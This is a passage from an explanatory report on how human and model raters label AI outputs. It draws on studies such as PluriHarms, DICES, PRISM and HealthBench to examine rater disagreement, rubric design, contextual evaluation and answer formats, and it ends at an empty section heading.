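Safety datasets often leave this information out. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 American raters to judge how harmful 150 prompts (requests someone might send to a chatbot) were on a scale from 0 to 100. The example for 0 was a question about the weather, and the example for 100 was a request for help with child trafficking. Between these points, raters followed their own values.

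To get borderline cases, Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 starting prompts, ranging from completely benign to unambiguously harmful. They then selected 150 prompts, aiming to take 64% from the three middle levels. Ratings varied most for prompts with middling to moderately high levels of harm. The results show where people disagree, but because the sample favors borderline prompts, they overstate how often people would disagree about everyday requests.

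One prompt that divided the raters asked what the academic literature records about self-harm. The prompt doesn't identify the sender, so each rater has to guess, and a rater who pictures someone in distress has far more reason for concern than one who pictures a researcher. Some of the disagreement in PluriHarms could disappear if raters knew who was asking, but the dataset can't show how much because no group rated the same prompts with that information.

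Features of the prompts, such as the type of action, its possible effects and the values involved, explained about 27% of the variance in ratings. Raters gave higher scores to prompts that involved harm to children, self-harm or crime than to those that involved psychological or social harm. Li and colleagues conclude that people give more weight to immediate, tangible dangers.

Other researchers have begun to include the user in the evaluation. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by In and colleagues, *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?*, as evidence that current systems still don't fully accommodate different users' safety standards. Li and colleagues also describe PENGUIN, a 2025 benchmark that tests whether a model tailors its answers to a user's profile. PENGUIN has no ratings of the same prompt by several people, so it can't show whether raters agree once they know who the user is.

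### Offence and the rater's background

Knowing the user helps less when the complaint is about offence, because raters partly report their own reactions. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) at Google examined this using two samples of conversations collected for LaMDA, in which people had tried to provoke the chatbot. They replaced the usual three raters with dozens or more, who read each conversation and judged the chatbot's last reply. The table compares the two samples with PluriHarms.

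| | DICES-990 | DICES-350 | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | 990 conversations | 350 conversations | 150 prompts |
| Raters recruited | 173, in the US and India | 123, in the US | 100, in the US |
| Ratings per text | 60–70 | 123, or 104 without unreliable raters | 100 |
| Scale | Yes, no or unsure on 24 safety criteria | Yes, no or unsure on 16 safety criteria | 0 to 100 for harmfulness |

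Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed these ratings by group. In their opening example, a user alludes to lynching and the chatbot replies cheerfully. Of 104 American raters, 61 called the conversation unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Among the 23 Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. They suggest that the history of racial violence against Black Americans explains the difference. The 35 raters who called it safe may not have misread anything, and more detail about the user would probably not make the groups agree.

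They chose that conversation to illustrate a point, so it doesn't show the typical size of the gap. The full analysis covered 252 raters and all 1,340 conversations, and used multilevel models to separate differences between raters from differences between conversations. Race and gender had strong combined effects, particularly for South Asian and East Asian women. Raters in every group responded to how harmful a conversation was, Indigenous and South Asian raters most strongly. Only ten raters identified as Indigenous, so the finding about them needs a larger sample before anyone relies on it.

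In PluriHarms, background accounted for much less, with personal traits together explaining only 2.3% of the variance in harm scores, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits. Scores were higher among raters who had seen more toxicity online or who used social media more often. Raters who were more educated, male or politically liberal tended to give lower scores. Race did not predict ratings by itself, though it slightly changed how much weight raters gave to harm to children.

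These results are compatible with those from DICES. More than a fifth of the conversations in DICES-350 were about race, and the raters judged what a chatbot had said, whereas PluriHarms covers requests on many subjects. A rater's background can strongly affect how they judge one kind of remark while hardly affecting how they judge the average prompt. Neither set of results supports predicting an individual's judgement from a few demographic facts.

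A rater's own earlier answers predict their other ratings better than average ratings do. Li and colleagues gave language models 100 rated prompts and asked them to predict ratings for the other 50. GPT-4.1's predictions were off by about 25 points out of 100 when it was given average ratings, and by about 20 when it was given the rater's own scores. GPT-5's errors were almost the same.

The five-point improvement shows that raters differ in ways a model can partly learn. It doesn't show that they differ in values, because the model could also be learning from earlier scores whether someone habitually uses the top or bottom of the scale. Part of the remaining error may come from raters who are inconsistent with themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues reanalysed PluriHarms alongside another dataset and report that excluding highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's harm verdict for 18.6%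 of prompts.

### Policy and its wording

Whether a response breaches a policy can depend on how the policy is worded. The LaMDA rules cover any content that "can be interpreted as a position for or against any candidate". Suppose a chatbot accurately reports that a senator running for re-election missed 40 votes last year. A supporter could take this as a criticism, so it breaches the rule. If the rule covered only content that argues for or against a candidate, the same sentence would comply, even with the same user and rater.

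Even precisely worded rules require some judgement. The LaMDA rules prohibit "gratuitous" profanity, so the rater must decide how much swearing is appropriate in a conversation. They also make an exception for sexual descriptions in educational or scientific contexts, so the rater needs to know the purpose of the text before applying the rule. Policies also change, so a label means little without a record of which version of the rules the rater used.

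Aroyo and colleagues compared crowd raters with the specialists who write such guidelines. One trust and safety expert labelled each conversation in DICES-350, and a panel of five experts verified the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority label in 34% of conversations. In 30% of conversations, the expert label was "unsafe" and the majority label was "safe"; in 4%, it was the reverse.

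Carelessness in the two groups is unlikely to explain such a one-sided pattern. The experts may have recognised breaches that the crowd missed, or had a lower threshold for harm. Majority voting also contributed, because a conversation that 50 of the 104 raters consider unsafe can still be labelled safe.

Combining each rater's own answers can also hide disagreement. In DICES, a single "yes" to any safety question made a rater's overall verdict "unsafe". If one rater objects only to an unfair stereotype and another only to the promotion of a brand, which the policy questions also cover, their overall verdicts match even though they disagree on both questions. The dataset includes the answers to the separate questions, which are needed to find out what the raters objected to.

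### How much a stated context or rule can remove

The attributes below are listed by how easily their variation can be removed, starting with the easiest. This order is a judgement based on the definitions and cases in this section and the previous one. The studies don't measure it directly.

| Attribute | What to state | What may still divide careful readers |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of policy | The exact rules and exceptions | Words such as "gratuitous" |
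| Groundedness | The source, the inferences allowed and the rule for partial support | What counts as common knowledge |
| Possible harm | Who will use the text, and for what | How likely the harm is and how much risk is acceptable |
| Coherence | The intended reader | Which missing links that reader can supply |
| Overall quality | The purpose, and the weight of each part | Taste |
| Offence | The speaker, audience and occasion | The reader's own history and values |

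Written rules settle disagreements about policy most easily, because policy writers can revise a rule whenever raters disagree about it. Groundedness is a close second, and the disputes over surnames show how narrow a useful rule can be. Rules help least with offence, because the label partly measures the reader's reaction. Context still matters for offence, since a slur quoted in a history lesson differs from one shouted at a neighbour.

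The middle of the table is the least certain. PluriHarms has a single harmfulness score, which can't separate a rater's fear of the consequences from dislike of the request. Its raters came from the United States, and those of DICES came from the United States and India. All of them worked in English, so neither dataset shows how far the pattern holds in other countries or languages.

A direct test would repeat the comparison with the nurses for every attribute on the same texts, adding the source rules, the user and the policy as context. If that context increased agreement on offence as much as agreement on policy breaches, the order in the table would be wrong.

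## Writing the criterion and stating the context

Before writing a question for raters, a developer has to decide whose judgement the labels should record. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls labelling prescriptive when raters apply a standard somebody else wrote, whatever they think of it, and descriptive when they report their own view.

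### One standard or each rater's own view

A social media company that wants a model to remove posts consistently under its content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying which posts different groups of people find hateful needs descriptive ones.

In a prescriptive project, raters are supposed to apply one standard, so a split vote means that somebody misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap, and the developer can fix either. In a descriptive project, raters report their own views, so a split may be what the researcher wanted to find. It may also be a rater's mistake, which is hard to spot without a correct answer to compare with. A kappa of 0.20 is therefore a warning in a prescriptive project but not necessarily in a descriptive one.

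Both approaches take a lot of work. Prescriptive guidelines require knowledge of the subject and never cover every case, and someone has to choose which belief they encode. Because that choice is written down, other people can dispute it. Descriptive labelling needs a defined population and dozens or even hundreds of raters per text, and reducing their answers to one gold label discards the differences between raters that the labelling was meant to capture.

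Röttger and colleagues compared the approaches by randomly dividing 60 raters into three groups and giving each group the same 200 Twitter posts. The table reports Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
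| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The last row is the most worrying because a developer who writes "meet the criteria" and adds a short definition probably believes that the raters are applying a standard. In this experiment, raters given those instructions agreed with each other no more than people giving personal opinions did, and the two groups didn't differ systematically in which posts divided them. Such labels are of little use as judgements against a standard, because the raters didn't apply one consistently, or as personal opinions, because the raters didn't know that their own views were wanted.

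The agreement score of 0.78 shows that 20 people can follow a detailed document, but the document may still define hate speech poorly, and other attributes may be harder to define. For feedback on language models, the prescriptive approach suits policy breaches and groundedness, where a written rule can settle most disputes. The descriptive approach suits offence and taste. Either could suit helpfulness, so a developer has to say which one they are using.

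### Agreement in the early feedback projects

The first projects to train language models on human preferences had trouble stating the criterion. Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, told raters of news summaries that a good summary "is useful and a good summary in general", which leaves "good" undefined. On another task, summarising Reddit posts, a researcher and a hired rater picked the same summary out of four about 38% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

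In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), the researchers compared pairs of summaries, so guessing would produce 50% agreement. They agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, between two summaries from the same trained model, and about 80% of the easiest, where one summary was the human-written reference. These figures are 30% and 60% of the way from guessing to perfect agreement. The researchers ran the project and presumably knew what they meant by a good summary, so misread instructions are unlikely to explain the 65%.

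In Stiennon and colleagues' study, agreement between researchers reached about 95% when they discussed a comparison. The discussion may have corrected a missed error, revealed that they had imagined different readers, or led someone to give way to a confident colleague, but the figure doesn't show which. In a subset of the data, individual hired raters agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the most common answer among three raters agreed with them 77% of the time.

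Kirk and colleagues list three more projects with low agreement between raters despite prescriptive guidelines: OpenAI's work on following instructions (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022), DeepMind's on dialogue (Glaese and colleagues, 2022) and Anthropic's on a helpful and harmless assistant (Bai and colleagues, 2022). They also note that the Anthropic project let raters "interpret these concepts as they see fit", so its design permitted some of the disagreement.

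This evidence is historical, and some of the disagreement was unavoidable because the texts were close in quality. Developers also should not simply aim for the highest agreement. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that doing so can leave a model with comparisons from which it can learn only superficial things.

### What happened when raters received the context

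An answer to "Is coffee good for you?" that praises antioxidants may be fine for most people and bad for someone with high blood pressure. In Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), *Contextualized Evaluations*, the researchers tested what happens when raters learn such facts about the user. They took 3,580 queries from five datasets used to evaluate language models and had GPT-4o sort them. About 76% were open-ended, 19% subjective and 18% incomplete, such as "What is the best team in the league?" (A query could be of more than one kind.)

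Three language models all labelled 1,881 of the queries as needing more context. The researchers used models to generate that context as follow-up questions with answers, about nine per query. For the coffee query, one question was "Do you have hypertension?" and the answer was "Yes". The answers describe invented users, and nobody knows what the people who sent the queries would have replied. But when 251 people checked a sample, majorities judged about 76% of the questions important and about 90% of the sets of possible answers realistic.

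Raters then compared answers from three pairs of models in three settings. In the baseline, neither the raters nor the models had the context. In the second setting, only the raters had it, and in the third, the models also received it before answering. Three people judged each of 100 examples per pair and setting, for 2,700 human ratings in total. Five model judges also rated each pair. The table shows agreement in percent.

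| Models compared | Raters | No context | Context for raters only | Context for raters and models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | 70.7 | 75.0 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | Model judges | 68.0 | 78.3 | 74.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | People | 66.0 | 71.3 | 74.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | Model judges | 64.0 | 74.6 | 74.9 |
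| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | People | 71.3 | 74.0 | 74.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | Model judges | 73.2 | 81.0 | 75.9 |

Agreement among model judges rose by roughly 3 to 10 points, and all six gains were statistically significant. Agreement among people rose mostly by 3 to 5 points, and only the largest of the six gains, almost 9 points, was statistically significant.

The human agreement percentages, from 66% to 76%, are also in about the same range as random guessing would produce. Malaviya and colleagues counted the share of raters who sided with the majority on each example, so an example where two of three raters agree scores 67%. If three people choose at random between two answers, all three agree a quarter of the time and two agree the rest of the time, for an average score of 75%. If they also choose "tie" a third of the time, the average is 63%.

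Another problem with the human gains is that only the people who received the context worked through a checklist. Before choosing an answer, they had to mark whether each one satisfied each constraint, such as being suitable for someone with hypertension. A shared checklist could raise agreement by itself, because it directs everyone's attention to the same points and can lead them to count the constraints each answer satisfies. Agreement was higher, between 77% and 83%, when the two answers satisfied different numbers of constraints, which fits this explanation.

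The model judges' agreement rose even though they did not have to fill in the checklist. This weakens the objection for model judges, although Malaviya and colleagues suspect that they check stated constraints systematically anyway. The objection still applies to people. A cleaner test would give one group of people the context without the checklist.

### Which ranking flipped

Context also changed which model won. The table shows how often, in percent, the majority preferred GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Flash. The rest are ties.

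| Who had the context | People: GPT-4o | People: Gemini | Model judges: GPT-4o | Model judges: Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40 | 49 | 39 | 53 |
| Raters only | 41 | 51 | 54 | 46 |
| Raters and models | 53 | 33 | 68 | 32 |

Among people, the ranking reversed only when the models had the context too. The same happened with Gemma and Jamba. Jamba led by 54 to 39 without context and by 50 to 37 when only the raters had it, but lost by 34 to 49 when the models also had it. In both cases people were then reading new answers, so the reversal may show that GPT-4o and Gemma were better at using information about a user, but it isn't a change in preference between the same answers. Model judges' preferences did change when the answers stayed the same, most clearly between GPT-4o and Gemini.

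Raters' explanations also support stating the context, independently of these rankings. Raters who had the context explained their choices more often by content and less often by style, length or formatting. The shift was 5 to 7 points, based on GPT-4o's classification of the explanations.

In HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark, physicians marked whether answers to medical queries met written criteria. They disagreed more when information was missing or the wording was ambiguous, but hardly more when medicine had no settled answer. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that physicians split on 22.5% of 29,511 cases. For some of the queries, a separate group of physicians had recorded whether anything was uncertain. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases where information was missing or the wording was ambiguous, 13.4% where only the medicine itself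 was uncertain, and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain.

Nobody asked the same doctors again with the missing facts filled in, so the link between missing facts and disagreement is an association and may not be causal. The type of uncertainty also explained only about 3% of the variation in which cases divided the doctors, so a developer who supplies every missing fact should still expect plenty of disagreement.

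### What a rubric adds

A rubric lists criteria and usually describes what earns each score. Raters can consider all the criteria together and give one overall score (a holistic rubric), or score each criterion separately (an analytic rubric). *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for evaluation with rubrics, scores criteria separately by default, and its developers also turned those scores into rewards for reinforcement learning. Rubrics can be long; *ResearchRubrics* (2025) contains 2,593 expert-written criteria for testing AI research assistants, about 26 per task.

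Splitting a judgement into parts shows which part raters disagree about, but it doesn't guarantee that they will agree more. In HealthBench, the criterion a doctor applied explained 15.8% of the variation in whether an answer passed, but only about 4% to 7% of the variation in whether doctors disagreed. Better wording alone therefore seems unlikely to remove most of those disagreements.

*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model scores for essays and for how well answers followed instructions. Adding representative examples and context to the rubric tended to raise agreement between people and model judges, while making the rubric more complex tended to lower it. Examples and context did not help every judge, though. For word choice in argumentative essays, adding them raised GPT-4o's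 rank correlation with people from 0.45 to 0.55 but lowered Llama 3.1 70B's from 0.55 to 0.51 (both models are now old).

Judges can also agree more with each other without judging any better. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, identified the rubric clauses on which five model judges disagreed most and had one of the five, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrite them. On news summaries, Krippendorff's alpha among the judges rose by 0.069. Rewriting the same number of other clauses had little effect, so the gain came from targeting the disputed ones. Yet the judges' rank correlation with human experts changed by −0.007, which is indistinguishable from zero. The rewriting apparently made the judges apply the clauses more consistently, but in a way that differed from the experts'. On medical conversations and chat replies, it produced no clear gain in agreement, either among the judges or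 with the experts.

### What rubrics leave out

The commonest omission is what to do when criteria conflict. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, give the example of someone who asks how to get to campus. Answer A describes walking and taking the bus and mentions the cost. Answer B recommends one option in a few words. The rubric has four criteria, and each answer passes two:

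| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B | Weights that favour A | Weights that favour B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | Pass | Fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | Pass | Fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | Fail | Pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | Fail | Pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |

A wins by 0.70 to 0.30 with one set of weights, and B wins by the same margin with the other. Nothing in the rubric favours either set, so a rater who picks a winner adds a preference of their own that the label doesn't record.

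Pan and colleagues gave six model judges exact scores for each criterion and told them to withhold a verdict whenever the criteria conflicted. The judges still chose a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts, depending on the model. In a similar test, models that reason before answering almost never broke the rule, but even a judge that follows rules perfectly needs the rule to be written down.

In the MultiPref dataset, people scored pairs of answers on several criteria and also chose the better answer overall. One analysis of these ratings used a rule that picked a winner only when one answer scored at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. When the rule was applied to a rater's own scores, it contradicted that rater's overall choice in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. When it was applied to the average scores of other raters, it did so in 28.8%. Raters' overall choices were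 consistent with their own scores, but different raters scored the answers differently. A rubric can therefore make disagreement between readers easier to see, by moving it from the overall verdict into the separate criteria, without reducing it.

A rubric written from one point of view will have blind spots, so *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) proposes generating criteria from several roles and pooling them. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, a poor rubric written by a language model can do more harm than having none.

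Criteria that are easy to score can also dominate the total. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three students of Korean language and literature scored 24 essays by language models and six by school students on a 100-point rubric. The models' essays had higher totals, largely because of formal features and organisation. The school students' essays ranked first or tied for first on creativity and natural phrasing, but the three readers agreed only weakly on those criteria. Dropping them to improve agreement would have removed the criteria on which the school students did well. With only three readers and six student essays, this is more an illustration than a general finding about essays.

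People can agree on the word for a criterion but mean different things by it. In *CALMA*, Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked students at MIT and professionals from India to talk to a history tutor and then suggest criteria for it. Both groups suggested "bias", but the MIT group mostly meant racial and cultural framing, while the Indian group mostly meant religious and colonial bias. The criterion "The answer is unbiased" would have satisfied both groups without specifying which kinds of bias to look for. To fix this, developers can have the groups discuss real answers and attach examples to each criterion.

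### Why criteria change during grading

People often can't say what they want until they have seen some outputs. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners use a tool that suggests criteria, asks for thumbs-up or thumbs-down grades and builds automatic checks from them. In the example task, a language model extracted the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets.

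Five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Some added a criterion after seeing a kind of bad output they hadn't thought of. Others reinterpreted a criterion they already had. Two at first rejected any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to accept those in which most entities were proper nouns. Another hadn't considered whether "#Nike" should count as "Nike" until both forms turned up.

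Drift in a rater's criteria makes labels inconsistent unless someone regrades the earlier outputs. If a rater relaxes the proper-noun rule after 30 outputs, the first 30 grades follow a stricter rule than the rest, and the dataset doesn't show where the rule changed. Trying to be consistent can also make labels worse. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, just to match earlier grades.

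Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely settle the criteria before people have judged outputs. Their study had nine participants and one main task, which is thin support for such a broad claim, and a long-standing content policy may need little revision. But the practical advice, to grade a small batch before settling the criterion, is easy to follow. One participant said that the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

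Revising a criterion can correct a rule that was too strict, but it can also lower the standard to suit whatever the model happens to produce. Accepting "mostly proper nouns" could be either. Whoever revises a criterion should therefore write down why the new version would serve the reader better, beyond the fact that the model often does what it allows.

### From "Is this summary good?" to a usable question

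Suppose a council publishes a 40-page report on closing a shopping street to cars, and a developer wants labels for summaries of it. The wording can improve in stages:

| Question | What raters still have to guess |
|---|---|
| Is this summary good? | The reader, the purpose and the acceptable length |
| How good is this summary, given that it is 100 words long? | The reader and the purpose |
| How good is this summary for a shopkeeper on the street? | What the shopkeeper needs it for |
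| Would this summary let a shopkeeper who hasn't read the report decide whether to object by Friday? | Which facts matter most, and what to do about errors |

Stiennon and colleagues used a question like the one about length. Kirk and colleagues suggest that if "good" is subjective, the question should name the individual the summary is for. The last version also names a decision the shopkeeper has to make, so raters can test the summary against it.

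For prescriptive labels, the developer next lists the criteria:

- The summary states which part of the street would close, and when.
- It explains how to object, and by what date.
- It mentions any exception for deliveries.
- The report supports every claim in it.

The developer also needs a rule for conflicts. Suppose summary A is accurate but omits the exception for deliveries, while summary B covers everything but gives March as the start of the closure, when the report gives May. The developer might decide that raters should always reject a summary with an unsupported claim about the closure or the deadline, then compare how many facts each summary covers, and mark the pair as undecided if that doesn't settle it. Under this rule, raters would choose A. Some shopkeepers might prefer B, because the wrong month wouldn't change their decision and the exception for deliveries might, so it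 would help to ask a few of them before settling on the rule.

The draft is now ready for a pilot, in which three raters judge 20 summaries and write a sentence explaining each verdict. One summary says "deliveries may continue", but the report allows them only before 10 a.m. Two raters pass it, but the third objects that it would mislead a baker with afternoon deliveries. The developer adds a rule that a statement fails if it leaves out a condition that could change the shopkeeper's decision, and attaches this summary as an example. The raters regrade all 20 summaries and then try the new version on 20 fresh ones. If no new disputes about the rules arise, the developer freezes the wording, dates it and records the version with every label.

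In a descriptive project, the developer would recruit shopkeepers from the street, ask them "Would this summary be enough for you to decide whether to object?" and keep every answer, without a list of criteria or a rule for conflicts. Only the shopkeepers can answer this question, whereas a careful rater from another town could apply the prescriptive version.

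## Choosing the raters and the form of the question

Developers can ask the person who made the request, a stranger who imagines that person, an expert, or a sample of the people the text will affect. The right choice depends on who has the information needed for the label.

### Asking the person who made the request

Search engineers usually hire strangers to label whether web pages are relevant to a query. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2024) checked such labels at Microsoft's Bing against the judgements of the people who had typed the queries. These searchers marked results as good, neutral or bad at or near the time of the search, when they still knew what they wanted. Their marks gave about 2.5 million pairs of a better and a worse result, and labellers were counted as accurate on a pair if they scored the better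 result higher.

Compared with typical crowd workers, Microsoft employees were 24% more accurate, the best-trained crowd workers were 19% more accurate, and a version of GPT-4 using the best prompt from Microsoft's experiments was 28% more accurate. These are relative gains, so they don't show how often anyone was right. Many of the searchers were Microsoft employees or contractors, which may have made them easier for other employees to predict. Employees' labels cost eight times as much as typical crowd labels.

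Hiring more raters won't correct a mistake that they all make. For example, someone who types the name of a bank may just want the bank's website, but raters who don't realise this may prefer a news article about the bank.

The person who requested a text is the best judge of whether it met her need, but not of everything else. A parent can say whether an explanation of antibiotics was easy to follow, but a doctor or nurse has to check the dose. A shopkeeper who asks a chatbot for a leaflet mocking cyclists may be delighted with it, but only cyclists can report whether it offends them.

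### When a few strangers supply most of the labels

Many projects ask raters to work out what a stranger meant by a request. In their survey of feedback learning, Kirk and colleagues warn that this is especially risky for questions about values, because raters may apply another person's values in a biased way.

They also found that a very small number of people gave most of the feedback. In Anthropic's 2022 project on a helpful and harmless assistant, 20 people gave 80% of it. In a 2021 project by Nakano and colleagues, five people gave half, or a tenth each on average, so one rater's preference for bullet points could affect a tenth of the labels. Most of the surveyed projects used fewer than 100 people, and only nine of 50 papers described their raters well.

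A small team is more of a problem for descriptive labels than for prescriptive ones, because descriptive labels are meant to record raters' own views, and 50,000 labels from 20 people still reflect only 20 people's tastes. Developers can limit how many labels any one person gives, and they should store a pseudonymous rater ID with every label so that others can check how many each person gave.

### What changed when 1,500 people were asked

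For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected feedback from 1,500 people from 75 countries. They recruited 300 people in the United Kingdom and 300 in the United States, roughly matched to the census, and ran 33 smaller studies elsewhere. Participants rated responses to prompts they had written themselves. Each was asked to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial.

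Up to four of 21 language models answered each participant's opening prompt. The participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they couldn't see, and then continued the conversation with the highest-rated model. This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings. Participants earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average, so their pay totalled about £15,750, or 23p per rating. Asking the people who write the prompts to rate the answers therefore need not be expensive.

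Rankings of the models depended on who gave the ratings. Llama 7B fell seven places when only participants in Asia were counted, and Mistral 7B rose seven places when only those in Africa were. Some of this could be chance, since even random samples of 100 people barely separated the ten best models. People also wrote about different things, which could explain some of the variation, but preferences still differed when Kirk and colleagues looked at near-identical prompts, such as "Does God exist?" from seven religious and seven non-religious participants.

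They then simulated letting a small panel choose one model for everyone. Panels of 100 American men tended to choose models that suited other people less well than those chosen by panels of 100 representative Americans. Panels of 100 White Americans chose models with a higher average rating across the population, but non-White participants were worse off.

No model came first in more than 45% of the American comparisons in which it appeared, usually against three others. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model should be expected to satisfy everyone. That may be true, but the 45% figure depends on how good a model's answers are from prompt to prompt as well as on raters' tastes. Even if everyone had the same taste, a model that wrote the best answer to only 45% of prompts would come first 45% of the time.

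PRISM's participants all spoke English and worked through one recruitment website. The researchers told the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, so the results provide little evidence about long texts. For a follow-up, *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the participants, from 52 countries, in 2025. They collected 67,821 judgements, or about 128 per person, compared with about 46 ratings per person in the original.

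PRISM-X also tested how well a model could predict a particular person's preferences. The researchers gave GPT-4o each participant's demographics, values and wishes for AI, then showed it the participant's conversations with four models. It picked the participant's top-ranked model in 40.1% of trials, compared with 25% for guessing. Participants' own scores and rankings agreed on the top model in 68.8% of trials, so GPT-4o closed about a third of the gap between guessing and the participants' own consistency. GPT-4o is an old model, and a human stranger might do better or worse, but even a detailed profile left out much of what decided people's choices.

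### What each answer format records

Suppose two shopkeepers read summaries A and B of the council's report. Each slightly prefers A, but one finds both summaries useful and the other finds both useless.

| Format | First shopkeeper | Second shopkeeper |
|---|---|---|
| Forced comparison | A | A |
| Comparison with ties | Tie | Tie |
| Scores from 0 to 100 | A 84, B 80 | A 14, B 10 |
| Separate accept-or-reject votes | Accept both | Reject both |

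The first two formats do not distinguish between the two shopkeepers. A tie option keeps a trivial preference from being recorded as a firm one, but separating the shopkeepers also requires a "neither is good" option. Kirk and colleagues found that most projects offered no such option. This is a particular problem for safety labels, because a rater who sees two dangerous answers still has to mark one as better.

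Scores keep the most information, because a developer can turn them into rankings later but can't recover them from rankings. PRISM's designers chose sliders for this reason, and because a slider records how strongly someone prefers an answer. They accept that sliders take more thought, add noise and make different people's scores harder to compare, since one person's 70 may be another's 50. Thomas and colleagues also consider a preference easier to give than an absolute label.

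In PRISM-X, each participant scored and ranked four conversations and said how much they would pay for a weekly subscription to each model. Scores and payment bids agreed on the best model 72.3% of the time. Behaviour, such as which model a participant wrote to first, was a poor substitute for asking, because it agreed with these direct answers only about 30% to 39% of the time.

Scores also revealed a difference that participants' first choices did not clearly show. One model had learned from each participant's own earlier feedback, and another from everyone's feedback combined. The personalised model scored 1.46 points higher out of 100, a statistically significant difference. A gap that small may not matter to a user, and rankings would be enough for a developer who only wants to find large differences.

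Accept-or-reject votes suit cases where several answers could serve. Raters judging a single text can likewise be allowed to "mark every reasonable answer". Someone checking the 558-minute running time of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy could then mark both "supported" and "unsupported", because each follows from a defensible reading of the rules. If she had to choose one, her label would depend partly on how she picks between two answers she finds reasonable. Allowing both marks makes sense when the instructions leave the matter open, but if a rule settles it, a second mark shows that the rater has misunderstood the rule.

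### Several acceptable answers to one prompt

A chatbot asked when Malaysia became independent could reasonably answer 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed, depending on what the user means. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Hidden Consensus* to argue that developers who keep only one winning answer from feedback lose other good ones.

Twenty Malaysians judged answers to 107 prompts about topics such as language, religion and work. Each prompt had three answers, and three participants voted on whether each answer was acceptable in the Malaysian context. Participants could accept any number of answers and had to explain every vote. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers each had majority support.

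Chua and colleagues interpret this as evidence of several coexisting points of view, each with its own support. A simple calculation shows why the 79% can't carry that interpretation. Participants accepted 625 of 963 times, or 64.9%. Suppose every vote were independent and had that same chance of being an acceptance, whatever the prompt or answer. An answer would then win a majority with probability

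0.649³ + 3 × 0.649² × 0.351 ≈ 0.717

and the chance that at least two of three answers did so would be

0.717³ + 3 × 0.717² × 0.283 ≈ 0.80

The study's other totals fit this assumption too:

| Answers with majority support | Prompts in the study | Prompts expected from independent votes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2.4 |
| One | 21 | 18.4 |
| Two | 44 | 46.7 |
| Three | 41 | 39.4 |

People who accept about two thirds of what they see will produce a figure near 79% without sharing any particular point of view. This doesn't mean that the participants voted at random. They gave reasons, and some of the examples are persuasive. On supporting Gaza at work, all three accepted practical advice, and two also accepted an answer that weighed moral principle against career obligations.

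Chua and colleagues respond to the objection that people were accepting answers indiscriminately by noting that participants agreed with the consensus 71% to 100% of the time, and that those who accepted more answers agreed with it no less often. However, an answer that one participant accepts needs only one more vote for a majority, and it would get that vote about 88% of the time if people voted independently at the same rate. A stronger test would have many more people vote on each prompt, then check whether the same groups accept the same kinds of answer across prompts.

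The study is more convincing about what is lost by choosing a single winner. Keeping only the top answer would discard at least one answer with majority support on 79% of these prompts, whatever the reason for that support. The choice of winner was also partly arbitrary, because 44 prompts had a tie for first place. Answer A won 57 prompts and B won 36, although B received more acceptances overall, 220 to 212. The tie-breaking rule may account for much of A's lead.

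A developer can avoid some of this loss by asking raters which answers are acceptable and which of those is best. A reward model could then learn that a runner-up is slightly worse than the best answer without learning that it is bad.

### How many raters to ask about each text

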